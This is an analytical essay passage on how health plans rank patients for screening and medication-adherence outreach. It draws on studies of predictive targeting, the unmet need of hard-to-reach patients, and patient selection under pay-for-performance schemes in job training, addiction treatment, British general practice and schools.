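Sharma and Wilder acknowledge that their comparison judges a rule only by people's outcomes, a limit that more data wouldn't remove. Someone might instead hold that an insurer that collects money for covering the driver owes her a real attempt to find her, whatever the odds of success. Changing how much each closed gap counts wouldn't capture that duty, and Sharma and Wilder accept that choosing people directly by vulnerability may suit such aims better.

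### Help for unemployed people

In *Is the Threat of Reemployment Services More Effective than the Services Themselves?*, Black, Smith and colleagues (2002) studied an experiment with risk-based targeting in Kentucky. The programme predicted how long people would claim unemployment benefits and required those with the longest predicted claims to attend employment and training services. The researchers found no evidence that these people benefited more than others.

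Liu and colleagues return to this study as a case where a better prediction didn't produce a better allocation. The model predicted the length of claims more accurately than other states' models, but predicted length was generally unrelated to the programme's effect. They also report that people with moderate scores gained most. Both findings can be true, because effects that rise and then fall as scores increase may show no overall trend. Athey and colleagues found the same rise and fall among students.

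However, much of the gains seem to have come from the requirement to attend, because people stopped claiming when they learned of it rather than after receiving the services. That doesn't carry over well to outreach by insurers, who can't require anyone to have a colonoscopy.

A plan with several call centres could easily copy the experiment's design. Each claimant had a score from 1 to 20, and each local office took people from the top until it ran out of places. Several people usually tied for the last places, so the office drew lots among them. Because offices had different numbers of places, the lotteries happened at different scores, and the researchers could estimate effects across much of the scale. Drawing lots wouldn't conflict with the plan's own ranking, because tied patients rank equally. But the plan would learn only about patients near the cut-offs. If every centre ran out of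 calls long before reaching people like the driver, it would learn nothing about them.

### When effects differ between groups

Ranking people by estimated effect can also shift help between racial groups. Liu and colleagues studied supervised release in Cook County, Illinois, where judges can release people before trial if they accept monitoring. The county used predicted risk to recommend whom to supervise. The estimated effect on court attendance was larger on average for white non-Hispanic people than for Black or white Hispanic people, so choosing by effect would tend to shift places to white non-Hispanic defendants.

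These estimates don't come from a randomised trial, and being chosen for surveillance is very different from being offered a screening, but the mechanism also applies to outreach. If callers speak only English, ranking people by effect will probably place those who speak little English lower until the plan hires callers who speak other languages and estimates the effects again.

### Why individual effects are hard to estimate

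The causal forest could not estimate effects accurately even with data on 25,000 students. It predicted gains of about 0 to 15 points in 2017, but Athey and colleagues found that the real differences were only about 63% to 79% as large as predicted. In one version, the quarter of students with the highest predicted effects gained slightly less than the quarter below, a difference that chance could easily explain. The simpler model did better because it had much less to estimate. Predicting who will renew is fairly easy, and the only other number to estimate was the factor by which reminders multiply the odds of renewing.

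Philipona, Mainetti and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating heterogeneous treatment effects from randomised trials*, tested a similar choice, between risk modelling and effect modelling, on simulated clinical trials. Risk modelling first predicts each person's risk of a bad outcome without treatment, then estimates how the treatment effect varies with that risk alone. Effect modelling allows the treatment effect to vary separately with each characteristic. In trials of 500 people, risk modelling was more accurate in most scenarios and never less accurate. It was still more accurate in most scenarios with 2,000 people. With 5,000, effect modelling was more accurate in about half the scenarios and risk modelling in about a quarter, with the rest tied.

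The simulated patients had only six characteristics. An insurer's records hold hundreds, so a plan would presumably need far more than 5,000 people before the flexible approach worked better. Risk modelling also had the advantage when outcomes were rarer, which matters for measures where few people close their gaps.

However, risk modelling misses any characteristic that changes the effect without changing the baseline risk. Philipona and colleagues think such characteristics are rare in medicine, but outreach may have an obvious one, which is whether the plan has a person's correct phone number. This may matter little to whether the person books a test unaided, but a call can't work without the right number.

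A model's assumption about how the effect of outreach varies with risk can also determine who is contacted last. Philipona and colleagues give the example of a treatment that halves everyone's risk. If outreach did the same, someone with a 90% chance of missing a screening would gain 45 percentage points, and someone with a 10% chance would gain 5. But a model that assumes outreach multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor, as the best simple model for the students did, would wrongly estimate the largest gains for people at middling risk and very small gains for those at the highest risk. Letting the factor vary with risk corrects most of the error. Athey and colleagues tried such a model and it did no better, so the constant factor was a reasonable fit for the students. A health plan that copied their formula without the same check might rank its hardest-to-reach members last because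 of the formula alone.

Even the more flexible models in the simulation tended to underestimate the benefit for people at high risk, at least in trials of 500. If the same happened in outreach, a health plan that ranked people by estimated effect would call somewhat fewer high-risk people than it should.

### Charting who gets a call

Athey and colleagues plot the renewal rate that each rule would produce for every possible number of reminders. A chart like this helps a manager decide how many calls are worth paying for, but it doesn't show who gets them. For that, a plan can plot the share of each group that falls above the cut-off at every length of list. If the plan in the worked example sorts by likelihood of closure, the chart contains these points:

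| Calls available | Group A called | Group B called | Group C called |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 75% | 0% | 0% |
| 500 | 100% | 33% | 0% |
| 700 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| 850 | 100% | 100% | 50% |

The plan could hire enough staff to double its calls from 300 to 600 and still not reach anyone in group C. Real scores overlap more than in this example, so the lines would rise gradually, but the plan could still use them to see how many more calls it would take to reach people who haven't seen a doctor for two years. If it could never afford that many, it needs a different ranking or some calls reserved for these people.

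The chart can mislead when a score is less accurate for some groups than for others. Two groups may have equal shares above the cut-off even though one misses far more care. A second chart, limited to people who missed the care without a call, would show how many of them the list would have included in each group. The plan can draw this chart only with data from people it didn't call, which is another use for a holdout group.

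## Whether hard-to-reach patients have the greatest unmet need

The objection to ranking patients by likelihood of closure assumes that the patients who are hardest to get screened also need screening most. This is partly true by definition, because unmet need includes how unlikely a patient is to get the care unaided. But unmet need also depends on how much a patient stands to lose by going without the care (b in the worked example), and it takes evidence to establish whether hard-to-reach patients have more to lose. If they had much less to lose than other patients, calling them last would do little harm.

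### Who doesn't complete a mammogram

Davis, Simpson and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Mammogram Screening Follow Through with Electronic Health Record*, studied 1,826 women aged 50 to 74 whose doctors at the Medical University of South Carolina had ordered a mammogram. They left out women who had the test on the day of the order. Of the rest, 52.6% had no completed mammogram on record 180 days later.

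The best model had an AUC (area under the ROC curve) of 0.626. Given one woman who missed the test and one who had it, the model would assign the higher risk to the woman who missed it only about 63% of the time, so it is poor at telling individual women apart. Yet among the 2.5% of women at highest predicted risk, about 89% didn't complete the test. Both figures can be right because the AUC measures how well the model ranks all the women, including the many with middling scores, while a few women have several warning signs at once.

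The 89% comes from about 46 women, and Davis and colleagues seem to have measured it on the same women they used to build the model, so it may be somewhat high. That top group contains only about 4% of the women who missed the test. By the paper's figures, a clinic would have to contact about 91% of everyone to include 95% of the women who missed it. The model could help a clinic decide whom to offer a lift or childcare, but for text messages it is hardly better than texting everyone on the list.

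Women from areas with the highest disability rates had about 1.7 times the odds of missing the test as women from areas with the lowest. Women with Medicaid had more than five times the odds of other women, but there were only 19 of them, and the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 25 times. The odds were 21% higher for each additional chronic condition, and a quarter lower for established patients who had seen a doctor there in the past year. Black women had 40% lower odds of missing the test than other women, which agrees with a 2018 state figure that 81% of Black women and 77% of white women had received a mammogram in the previous two years.

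### Past attendance, income and distance

In models of missed appointments, past attendance does most of the predicting. At the Los Angeles joint replacement clinic described earlier, Alananzeh and colleagues found that the odds of missing a visit rose by about 26% for every 10 percentage points of previous visits a patient had missed. Their counts give these rates:

| Patients | Missed their latest appointment |
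|---|---|
| Everyone | 6.9% |
| Missed their previous visit to the clinic | 19.9% |
| Medicaid | 14.2% |
| Private insurance | 5.2% |
| Out of work through disability | 14.1% |
| Dementia | 11.8% |
| Needed an interpreter | 10.6% |
| Black | 9.9% |
| White | 5.7% |
| Asian | 4.3% |

Many patients belong to several of these groups. Medicaid patients had 2.7 times the odds of not attending compared with other patients, but only 1.4 times after Alananzeh and colleagues adjusted for past attendance and other factors. A model without income data may therefore still rank poorer patients as unlikely to come, because their attendance records contain much of the same information.

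Yang, Madanian and Parry (2024), in *Enhancing Health Equity by Predicting Missed Appointments in Health Care*, used five years of records from a New Zealand hospital district to predict missed appointments, with an AUC of 0.92. Past missed appointments, age, ethnicity and the wait between booking and visit contributed most to the predictions. Neighbourhood deprivation had a much weaker association with missed visits than past attendance did. Patients there missed only about 5% of appointments, and at that rate fewer than one in four of the visits the model flagged would be missed. The South Carolina model had a far lower AUC but was right about most of the women at the top of its list, partly because more than half of the women missed the test.

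The evidence on distance is mixed. Yang and colleagues cite one study in which patients who lived further away missed more appointments and another that contradicted it. In South Carolina, women from outside the county had 39% higher odds of having no completed mammogram, but some of them may have had one nearer home.

None of this shows why a patient stayed away. A patient with a record of missed visits could be unable to get time off work or could have decided against treatment, and a health plan would have different obligations in each case.

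### What people lose by missing a screening

*First mammography screening participation and breast cancer incidence and mortality* (Ma, He and colleagues, 2025) followed 432,775 women in Stockholm for up to 25 years from their first invitation to screening. About a third didn't attend that first screening. These women went on to attend an average of 4.8 of the programme's ten screenings, compared with 8.7 among women who came the first time.

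Non-attendance followed a familiar pattern by income and country of birth. By the paper's counts, 46% of women in the lowest income band missed the first screening, compared with 26% in the highest. Among women born outside Sweden, 40% missed it, compared with 29% of those born there.

Both groups developed breast cancer at about the same rate, 7.6% among women who missed the first screening and 7.8% among those who attended. But among the women with cancer, 3.9% of those who had missed it were diagnosed at stage IV, when cancer has spread to distant organs, compared with 1.2% of those who had attended. Over 25 years, 9.9 per 1,000 of the women who missed the first screening died of breast cancer, compared with 7.0 per 1,000 of those who attended, or one extra death for about every 345 women who missed it.

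Missed screening probably caused only part of this difference. After adjustment for income, illness and other factors, women who missed the first screening had a 40% higher death rate from breast cancer, but also a 27% higher death rate from other causes, which mammograms can't prevent. Ma and colleagues see the larger increase for breast cancer as a sign that late detection matters, and the difference in stage supports this. They also concede that the mortality difference is at least as large as the effect of screening in Swedish randomised trials, which suggests that other differences between the women explain some of it.

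When making an outreach list, it would help to know whether someone who has never had a test is worse off than someone who is a little overdue. *Delayed mammography screening and advanced breast cancer* (Wang, Shih and colleagues, 2026) compared the two among 13,892 women with breast cancer in Taiwan. Advanced cancer here means stage III or IV, and the odds ratios compare each group with women who had a mammogram in the two years before diagnosis.

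| Last mammogram before diagnosis | Women | Advanced at diagnosis | Adjusted odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 2 years | 3,763 | 9.0% | 1 |
| 3 to 4 years | 404 | 12.1% | 1.57 |
| More than 4 years | 1,407 | 11.7% | 1.38 |
| Never | 8,318 | 20.1% | 2.16 |

The odds don't rise steadily with the delay. Women who were a year or two late did no better than women who were much later, though the 3-to-4-year group is small. The odds differ more between women who had been screened before and women who never had. The study probably exaggerates the benefit of a recent mammogram, because it seems to count the mammogram that found the cancer as recent, and screening is designed to find small tumours. It also includes only women who got cancer, so it can't show how many overdue women came to no harm.

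*Effectiveness of Screening Using Fecal Occult Blood Testing and Colonoscopy*, a Japanese study, suggests a similar pattern in bowel screening. In the more cautious of its two analyses, advanced colorectal cancer was 35% less common among people who had taken one stool test than among people who had taken none, and 42% less common among those who had taken two or three. Most of the difference appeared with the first test. People who had taken two or three tests also had a 23% lower death rate from causes other than colorectal cancer, so they were probably healthier to begin with.

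If these patterns are real, someone of the bus driver's age who has never been tested may have a stronger claim to a call than she does, because she had a colonoscopy in 2013. People who have never been tested can make up much of a list of open gaps. *Colorectal cancer screening with faecal immunochemical test* (Heyman, Blom and Saraste, 2023) followed 26,541 people in the Stockholm area through three invitations to take a stool test. It found that 61% took every test and 19% took none. An average of 28.5% of invitations went unanswered in each round, so the people who took none account for about two-thirds of the missed tests.

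### How much more a closure is worth

Comparing people who accept screening with people who refuse it can badly overstate how much the test would help those who refuse. *Invitation for FOBt screening and colorectal cancer mortality* (Blanks, Alison and Reeves, 2025) found that in the Million Women Study, a British cohort, women who declined bowel screening had twice the colorectal cancer mortality of women who accepted. The women who declined also had twice the mortality from all causes, smoked more and lived in more deprived areas.

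The same paper includes a fairer comparison. As the English programme expanded, birth year and postcode determined which older women received invitations. Over about 12 years, colorectal cancer killed 6.4 per 1,000 women in the group due for invitation and 7.1 per 1,000 in the other group, a difference of about 10% before adjusting for age. The effect of taking the test must be larger, since not everyone accepts an invitation, but it is unlikely to account for a doubling.

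The worked example assumed that closing a gap in group C, the patients least likely to act unaided, was worth five times as much as closing one in group A and 2.5 times as much as closing one in group B. The Stockholm data don't support so large a difference for mammograms, since women who stayed away were no more likely to get breast cancer than women who attended. Their greater need seems to come mainly from how often they go unscreened. The difference may be larger for bowel cancer. *Lifestyle predictors for inconsistent participation to fecal based colorectal cancer screening* notes that people with lifestyle risk factors for the disease, such as smoking and inactivity, take part in screening less.

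This weakens the example's conclusion that calls to C do more good than calls to B. That is true only if a closure in C is worth at least 1.9 times as much as one in B, and a doubling of colorectal mortality would barely make it so, even if screening could prevent all the extra deaths. Calls to C still do more good than calls to A, even if every closure is worth the same, because they add twice as many closures. The case against starting with the people most likely to close their gaps therefore holds even if hard-to-reach patients are no sicker than others, provided that calls have a larger effect on them than on people who would have come anyway, and the trials disagree about whether they do.

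### Just below 80% and far below it

For medicines, the easy targets are patients whose proportion of days covered (PDC) is a little below the 80% threshold. *Statin adherence improves with age and subsequent treatment sequences* reports that 64.5% of statin users had a PDC of at least 80%, while 12.5% were below 50%. The other 23% were in between, so about two-thirds of the patients who missed the threshold were within 30 percentage points of it.

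Those patients may have more at stake than their position suggests. *Adherence and related cardiovascular outcomes to single pill vs. separate pill administration* (Rea, Morabito and colleagues, 2023) followed 56,420 people in Lombardy, Italy, who were taking three blood pressure drugs. It measured their PDC over one year and then counted admissions for stroke, heart attack and heart failure. Patients with a PDC between 50% and 75% had an 8% lower risk of admission than those under 25%, and patients above 75% had a 26% lower risk.

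Suppose adherence caused these differences. If the least adherent patients' risk is set at 100, raising a patient from under 25% adherence to over 75% would lower her risk by 26 points, and raising one from the middle band to the top would lower it by 18. The first gain is about 1.4 times the second, but it is probably more than 1.4 times as hard to achieve. A call that moved one of the least adherent patients only to the middle band would lower her risk by 8 points. On these figures, a plan that phones the patients nearest the line may also be choosing those whom a call helps most.

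There are two reasons for doubt. The first is that Rea and colleagues counted a day as covered only if the patient had all three drugs. Some patients took them as two separate pills, and one who stopped a single pill would count as uncovered while still getting part of the treatment. That would make very low adherence look less dangerous than it is. The second is that people who take their tablets reliably tend to differ in other ways too. Su, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Association between medication adherence and cardiovascular outcomes*, studied 36,211 Canadians with both diabetes and high blood pressure. Those with a PDC of at least 80% for statins had a 32% lower death rate than those below 80%, but no clear reduction in heart disease and stroke, which statins are meant to prevent. There were only 519 such events, so the study could have missed a real reduction. Still, the pattern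 suggests that something besides the tablets lowered the death rate.

Comparisons of patients above and below the 80% adherence threshold give mixed results for hospital use. The review *Improving medication adherence in type 2 diabetes* cites a meta-analysis in which good adherence was associated with a 10% lower risk of hospital admission. In *Treatment patterns and adherence to lipid-lowering therapy, LDL-C control, clinical outcomes*, similar numbers of patients with cardiovascular disease were admitted to hospital on either side of the threshold.

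It is also unclear whether the people who miss doses are the ones at highest risk. *Statin adherence among patients with hypertension in Swedish primary health care* reports that 65.5% of patients who already had cardiovascular disease passed 80% adherence, compared with 54.0% of those taking a statin to prevent a first heart attack or stroke. This goes against the idea that hard-to-reach patients have the greatest need, since the higher-risk patients were more adherent. But according to *Hypertension Medication and Medicare Beneficiaries*, 28.4% of people who said they did not take their medicines as prescribed were in fair or poor health, compared with 16.4% of those who took them. The people who did not take them as prescribed were also about twice as likely to have difficulty with three or more everyday activities, such as washing or dressing.

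The two findings are compatible because a heart attack gives someone a reason to take a statin, while poor general health makes any prescription harder to manage. A plan could act on both findings by looking below the cutoff for patients who already have heart disease. In Sweden, about a third of patients with heart disease were below the cutoff.

### Why records of past care understate need

A model can learn about patients only from the care they have had. In 2019, Obermeyer and colleagues published a study in *Science* of an algorithm that a large US health system used to choose patients for intensive help. The algorithm predicted future spending, on the assumption that sicker people cost more to treat.

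In a hypothetical example, two patients each need $10,000 worth of care a year. One gets all of it, and the other, who can't easily take time off work, gets $6,000 worth. A model that predicts spending perfectly will score them at 10,000 and 6,000. If the programme admits people who score above 8,000, it will admit only the first. More data won't help, because the model's predictions of spending are already accurate.

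NIHCM's *Can We Improve Racial Equity When Targeting Care Management Programs?* summarises a study of 43,539 white and 6,079 Black patients. At the score threshold for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8. The researchers then replaced healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the threshold. This raised the Black share of the programme from 18% to 47%. When they changed the model to predict chronic illnesses as well as spending, the bias fell by 84%.

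A model that predicts gap closure has a different target, but it can penalise low use of care more directly. Someone with few visits gets a low score because patients with few visits are in fact less likely to come. This may not always hurt the same groups, since Black women in the South Carolina mammogram example were more likely than others to complete the test. A plan would therefore have to check each measure separately.

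Leaving past health care use out of a model creates other problems. *Evaluation of a National Health Service Machine-Learning Model for Hypertension Case-Finding* (Ihenetu, Alkhatib and colleagues, 2026) assessed a system for finding undiagnosed high blood pressure in North West London. Its developers had left out other illnesses and medicines to avoid favouring people who see doctors often. The resulting model relied mostly on age. It flagged 96% of people in their seventies but only 17 of the 485,253 people in their thirties. Among those in their thirties whom doctors checked over the following year, 2.2% were found to have high blood pressure.

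The evaluation could cover only people who had been to a doctor. It could not check the model's predictions for the 81% of the 1.8 million people who had neither a blood pressure reading nor a diagnosis on record for the year. Doctors had checked 24% of women and 14% of men, but found high blood pressure in 3.7% of the women they checked and 6.2% of the men. Men, who had less contact with doctors, therefore seemed to have more undetected illness, though they may wait to see a doctor until they feel unwell. By contrast, people in the poorest areas were more likely to have been checked than people in the richest.

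### When an open gap isn't a need

Some people with open gaps have already had the test. An insurer usually has a claim for any test it paid for, wherever the patient had it, but may have no record of one that a previous insurer covered. A colonoscopy counts for ten years, so a woman who had one at 62 through her employer's insurance can look overdue when she joins a Medicare plan at 65. Hospitals have records of their own tests but often not of those done elsewhere. Davis and colleagues excluded mammogram orders that the hospital had sent to other providers, but still suspected that some women in their "missed" group had been screened.

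The Stockholm data may contain the same error. Women whose mother and sister had both had breast cancer missed the first screening more often than women with no such family history (41% against 32%). Lack of interest seems an unlikely explanation, since these women had the most reason to worry. Ma and colleagues note that some women with a strong family history have scans outside the programme after genetic counselling, and the register doesn't record those scans.

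A plan could estimate what share of its low-scoring members have already had the test by having a nurse investigate 200 of them chosen at random. If half had, the estimate would have a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points. Closing the gap for members who have had the test means obtaining a record, which raises the plan's rate without improving anyone's health.

Other patients have refused. A man who declines a colonoscopy after hearing its benefits and risks may still be worse off without it, but another call won't meet any need he recognises. He still counts in the HEDIS denominator, though some payment schemes elsewhere let doctors exclude such patients. Ranking him low because his gap is unlikely to close is correct. However, he is hard to distinguish from someone who said no to a stranger on the phone before hearing what the test involved. The Stockholm register has this problem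 too, because it puts women who cancelled their appointment in the same category as women who never replied. A plan that recorded who had explained the test to each patient, and when, could stop calling the first patient and try the second again.

The last group would gain little because of age or illness. The colorectal measure's exclusions miss some of them. For example, a patient with advanced heart failure but no recorded frailty is still included. Such patients also tend to miss screening. In Stockholm, 43% of the women with the most serious illnesses missed the first mammogram, compared with 32% of those with none. Being ranked near the bottom of a screening list may benefit these patients.

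Age alone is a weaker reason to stop calling patients. In Taiwan, the difference in cancer stage at diagnosis between women with and without a previous mammogram was at least as large after 70 as between 40 and 69. *Screening History, Stage at Diagnosis, and Mortality in Screen-Detected Breast Cancer* also links previous screening to lower breast cancer mortality in American women aged 70 and over. Part of that link may arise because finding a cancer earlier lengthens the time between diagnosis and death, even if the woman dies on the same day she would have otherwise.

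Serious illness can also lower a patient's need for one service and raise it for another. A patient with heart failure may gain little from a colonoscopy whose benefit is ten years away, but she could be seriously harmed this month if she runs out of her blood pressure tablets. Some products use one engagement score for every measure, and a plan that does this will rank her low on both outreach lists.

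## Whether payment for measured quality leads to patient selection

Schools, hospitals and job-training centres were choosing whom to help under performance pay long before they had predictive models. An organisation paid on measured results can favour easy patients over difficult ones in three ways. It can refuse difficult patients or drop them later, keep treating them but exclude them from the measure, or include them in the measure but spend its time on other patients.

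A Medicare Advantage plan has to accept nearly any eligible person who applies, and CMS decides who belongs in each quality measure's denominator. An insurer with a call list can therefore select patients mostly by how hard it tries to reach them. Most of the research is about refusing patients or excluding them from measures, probably because both leave records that researchers can count.

### Refusing or dropping patients

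Much of the writing on cream-skimming is about US job training in the 1980s and 1990s. Under the Job Training Partnership Act, the government judged local centres by how many trainees had jobs, and at what wages, when training ended or soon afterwards. A centre could therefore do well by accepting people who would have found work anyway. Selecting them is the same mistake as sorting a call list by likelihood of closure.

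Heckman, Heinrich and Smith (2002), in *The Performance of Performance Standards*, compared these short-term results with the programme's longer-term effects on trainees. The two were only weakly related, and sometimes negatively. But they also found that cream-skimming, or choosing trainees who were likely to succeed, hardly changed the total benefit of the training, though it could still determine who got a place.

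The clearest case in health care comes from Maine, which in 1992 introduced the first US contract to tie payment for addiction treatment to results. Shen (2003) used the state's admission and discharge records for 1991 to 1995 to test whether outpatient programmes responded by taking easier clients. The contract covered clients funded by the state's Office of Substance Abuse but not those on Medicaid, who served as the control group. After the contract began, the percentage of state-funded clients classed as "most severe" dropped by 7 percent, while the percentage among Medicaid clients rose by 2 percent. A regression that adjusted for other differences also showed a significant fall among state-funded clients.

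This is fairly strong evidence of selection, because a general change in Maine's drug problems should have affected both groups. It is less clear what happened to the severe clients who no longer appeared in outpatient care. Some may have gone without treatment, but others may have entered residential programmes, which might have suited them better.

Maine later revised its contract. *Incentives in a public addiction treatment system* (Stewart, Reif and colleagues, 2018) compared programmes with and without incentives before and after the 2008 change, using records on 38,932 clients. Client severity rose in both groups, with no difference between them, so the programmes with incentives don't seem to have turned away more difficult clients. But their waiting times, which the contract paid them to reduce, didn't improve relative to those of the other programmes. Incentives too weak to reduce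 waiting times may also be too weak to cause patient selection, so this result is little evidence about the effect of stronger incentives.

Delaware's experience is more reassuring because its contract did seem to change behaviour. The systematic review *Association of Alternative Payment and Delivery Models With Outcomes for Mental Health* reports that after the state began rewarding outpatient programmes for active participation and completed treatment in 2002, more patients met the participation requirements, even though patients appeared to be getting more severely ill. If programmes had been turning away hard cases, severity should have fallen.

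The evidence from surgery is mixed too. *How Financial and Reputational Incentives Can Be Used to Improve Medical Care* (Roland and Dudley, 2015) cites evidence that New York heart surgeons became more reluctant to operate on Black and Hispanic patients after the state began publishing surgical results, though this threatened surgeons' reputations rather than their pay. *A pain relieving reimbursement program?* found that after Stockholm began linking payment to surgical results, a larger share of patients had other illnesses or had been born outside Europe, but patients also had higher incomes. A scheme can preserve sick people's access while poorer people's access declines, and a study that looked only at illness would miss this.

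A recent Medicare study shows how hard selection is to identify even with detailed records. *Physician and Hospital Performance in Medicare's Updated Bundled-Payment Model for Joint Replacement* examined a scheme that sets a single price for an operation and the care that follows. Physician groups in the scheme had healthier patients than other groups both before and after it started. Over time, a smaller share of their patients had recently been in hospital, but a larger share had been in a skilled nursing facility. The researchers call these findings exploratory and don't claim that the scheme caused them. The scheme also rewards low spending, so its doctors have a different reason to avoid sick patients than a health plan does when it is trying to raise a screening rate.

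### Leaving patients out of the count

Taiwan lets doctors decide which of their diabetic patients join its pay-for-performance scheme. Doctors must give each enrolled patient diabetes education and at least three check-ups a year with blood tests, and doctors who rank in the top quarter for quality earn extra. Patients who aren't enrolled keep their national insurance, but their care doesn't affect the doctor's results.

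*A pay-for-performance program in Taiwan improved care for some diabetes patients* (Chang, Lin and Aron, 2012) covers the program's first five years. Enrolled patients received all or nearly all of the recommended care, but they were a minority of people with diabetes, and the researchers concluded that doctors were "cherry-picking" the healthiest. Chen, Chung and colleagues (2011) compared 146,481 patients enrolled in 2007 with 737,971 who were not. Older patients and those with more illnesses, or more severe ones, were less likely to be enrolled. The program's excellent results therefore came from only about one in six diabetes patients, who were healthier as a group than the rest.

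*Participation and Outcomes among Disabled and Non-Disabled People* (Kuo, Tsai and Kung, 2023) gives a better idea of how large the differences were. It matched 110,645 disabled people who had developed diabetes with the same number of people without disabilities, so that the groups were similar in age, sex and illness.

| Patients | Disabled, enrolled | Not disabled, enrolled |
|---|---|---|
| All | 20.1% | 23.2% |
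| Several other illnesses | 10.8% | 14.5% |
| Severe diabetes complications | 9.1% | 13.2% |

After further adjustment, disabled people had 11% lower odds of being in the scheme. The gap was larger for people with severe complications, who were about half as likely to be enrolled as the average patient.

Disabled people in the scheme had a 59% lower death rate than disabled people outside it, and the difference for people without disabilities was 53%. Kuo and colleagues take this to mean that the scheme helps disabled people more. I doubt these figures measure the scheme's benefit, because patient education and three check-ups a year are unlikely to prevent more than half of all deaths. If doctors mostly enrolled patients who were already healthier, the death rates would differ greatly even if the scheme did nothing.

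None of these studies shows directly why the sicker patients were not enrolled. Doctors had a financial reason not to enrol them, but a patient with kidney failure may also not enrol because she gets most of her care from a specialist or finds extra visits exhausting. It is hard to say how much of the pattern is due to money without a comparable group of doctors who enrolled patients but had no bonus to gain.

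British general practice provides a better test of motive. In 2004 the National Health Service began paying practices according to 146 quality indicators, under the Quality and Outcomes Framework. In 2005/06 the average practice could earn about £130,000 from it. To avoid pushing doctors into inappropriate treatment, the framework lets them exclude individual patients from an indicator, a practice known as exception reporting. A doctor can exclude someone who is terminally ill, who refuses treatment, or who has not responded to three invitations within twelve months. Someone like the bus driver could therefore be excluded for not responding to three letters sent to an old address.

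Excluding patients can be much easier than treating them. On one heart disease indicator, payment rose in a straight line until 70% of eligible patients had their blood pressure under control. Suppose a practice has 100 such patients and has controlled the blood pressure of 60. It can earn the full payment by doing the same for ten more, or by excluding 15 of the other 40, since 60 out of 85 is just over 70%.

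Most practices seem to have used this power sparingly. Doran and colleagues (2006) found that the median exclusion rate in England was 6% in the first year, though 1% of practices excluded more than 15% of patients. According to *Disparities and Risk Adjustment*, an annotated bibliography from the University of Minnesota, a later study put the median at 5.3% for 2005/06 and the cost of exclusions at about 1.5% of the scheme's payments. *Exempting dissenting patients from pay for performance schemes* reports a median of 2.7% across 8,229 practices and 37 indicators in 2008/09, and attributes only a small part of this to patients who had refused. The fall from 6% to 2.7% may overstate the change because the studies may not have used the same indicators.

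Gravelle, Sutton and Ma (2007), in *Doctor Behaviour Under a Pay for Performance Contract*, looked for wrongful exclusion of patients in the records of 916 Scottish practices. The payment for each point rose by 75% between the first and second years. This gave practices that had finished the first year below the upper threshold for an indicator more to gain by excluding patients, while practices already above it had nothing to gain. The practices that had been below went on to exclude more patients. From the difference, Gravelle and colleagues estimate that these practices may have wrongly excluded 0.87% of patients, about one in nine of all those excluded.

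The test is clever because both sets of practices faced the same rules and differed mainly in how much they stood to gain from an exclusion. But it can't prove that any particular exclusion was wrong. A practice that did badly in its first year may have gone through its records and found dying patients it should have excluded all along.

The same study contains evidence that doctors often ignore the incentive. In 2005/06, more than 90% of practices were above the upper thresholds and could have treated 12.4% fewer patients without losing any income.

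Knowing which patients were excluded doesn't show why doctors excluded them. *Exclusion of patients from quality measurement of diabetes care*, a study of 23 London practices, found that excluded patients were less likely to reach their treatment targets. *The impact of primary care funding on health inequalities*, a review of earlier reviews, reports that practices were slightly more likely to exclude patients who were older, poorer or had several illnesses, and that these patients were more likely to die in the following year. These findings are consistent with doctors sparing dying people pointless treatment, but also with doctors giving up on sick people who could have been helped.

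*Opting out of the Quality and Outcomes Framework (QOF)* found that practices that left the payment scheme recorded fewer exclusions. This may be because money had been driving exclusions, or because practices no longer paid on an indicator have less reason to record even justified ones. The study had no data on whether exclusions were justified.

There is a good argument for allowing exclusions even if some doctors abuse them. Doran and colleagues, quoted in Contemporary Pediatrics' *Exception reporting improves pay performance benefits*, point out that exclusions weaken the incentive to refuse care to difficult patients. A doctor who can leave a patient out of the count has no financial reason to remove her from the practice, but also none to send her a fourth invitation. Under the American measures, the driver's plan still has something to gain from closing her gap if anyone can find her.

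### Giving less effort to patients who still count

Schools offer the best evidence on this kind of selection, because test scores show how much each pupil gained as well as whether the pupil passed. In *Left Behind by Design*, Neal and Schanzenbach (2010) studied Chicago schools after two reforms that judged schools by the share of pupils who reached a set standard. They compared pupils tested under each reform with earlier pupils who had started with similar scores. Pupils in the middle of the range scored higher in reading and maths than their earlier counterparts, but the weakest pupils did not. Neal and Schanzenbach suggest that the position of the pass mark determined how teachers divided their time.

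The weakest pupils were still in class and were still counted. But a teacher with a few months to raise the pass rate could do more by helping a pupil five marks short of passing than one forty marks short. An insurer that phones patients just below the 80% adherence threshold is in much the same position. But the study measured scores rather than teachers' time, so some of the pattern might come from lessons that happened to suit pupils in the middle.

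Mullen, Frank and Rosenthal (2009), in *Can You Get What You Pay For?*, show why any payment with a threshold has this effect. In their model, a medical group earns a bonus r if its measured rate reaches a target T. The measured rate depends partly on the group's true quality q and partly on chance. The extra income that the group can expect from a small improvement is

r × f(q − T),

where f is the probability density of the chance part. For a typical bell-shaped f, this is largest when q equals T and close to zero when q is far above or below it. Mullen and colleagues apply the formula to whole medical groups, but the same reasoning holds for a single pupil near a pass mark or a single patient near the adherence threshold.

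Mullen and colleagues then tested the effect of real bonuses. In 2002 PacifiCare, a health insurer, announced payments to Californian medical groups that scored high enough to have been in the previous year's top quarter on any of five clinical measures, including breast and cervical screening. An average-sized group could earn up to $29,667 a year from these payments. A larger programme run jointly with other insurers followed. The researchers compared the Californian groups with PacifiCare's groups in the Pacific Northwest, which had public reporting but no bonuses. Some of the rewarded measures improved, and they improved more when the expected bonus was larger, but the researchers found no major improvement and no notable disruption to other care.

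These are the measures most like the driver's, but the study can't show whether people like her lost out. Mullen and colleagues assume that medical groups couldn't improve their scores by selecting patients, partly because the National Committee for Quality Assurance audits the measures. An audit can stop a group from deleting people from the denominator, but not from choosing which of the people in it to phone.

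Suppose two medical groups each have 1,000 women due for a mammogram, half of whom see a doctor regularly. Both groups raise their screening rate from 60% to 66%. One finds all 60 extra women among those who see a doctor regularly, while the other finds 30 in each half. Their published rates are identical, so telling them apart requires data on individual patients, including some sign, recorded before the bonus began, of how easy each one was to reach.

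The Premier hospital demonstration produced patient-level data, but only on people already in hospital. Medicare paid participating hospitals a 2% bonus for each condition on which they ranked in the top tenth, and 1% for each on which they ranked in the next tenth. *The Impact of Pay-for-Performance on Quality of Care for Minority Patients* (Epstein, Jha and Orav, 2014) compared 250 of these hospitals with 3,507 others between 2004 and 2008. It scored each patient by the share of recommended steps the patient received.

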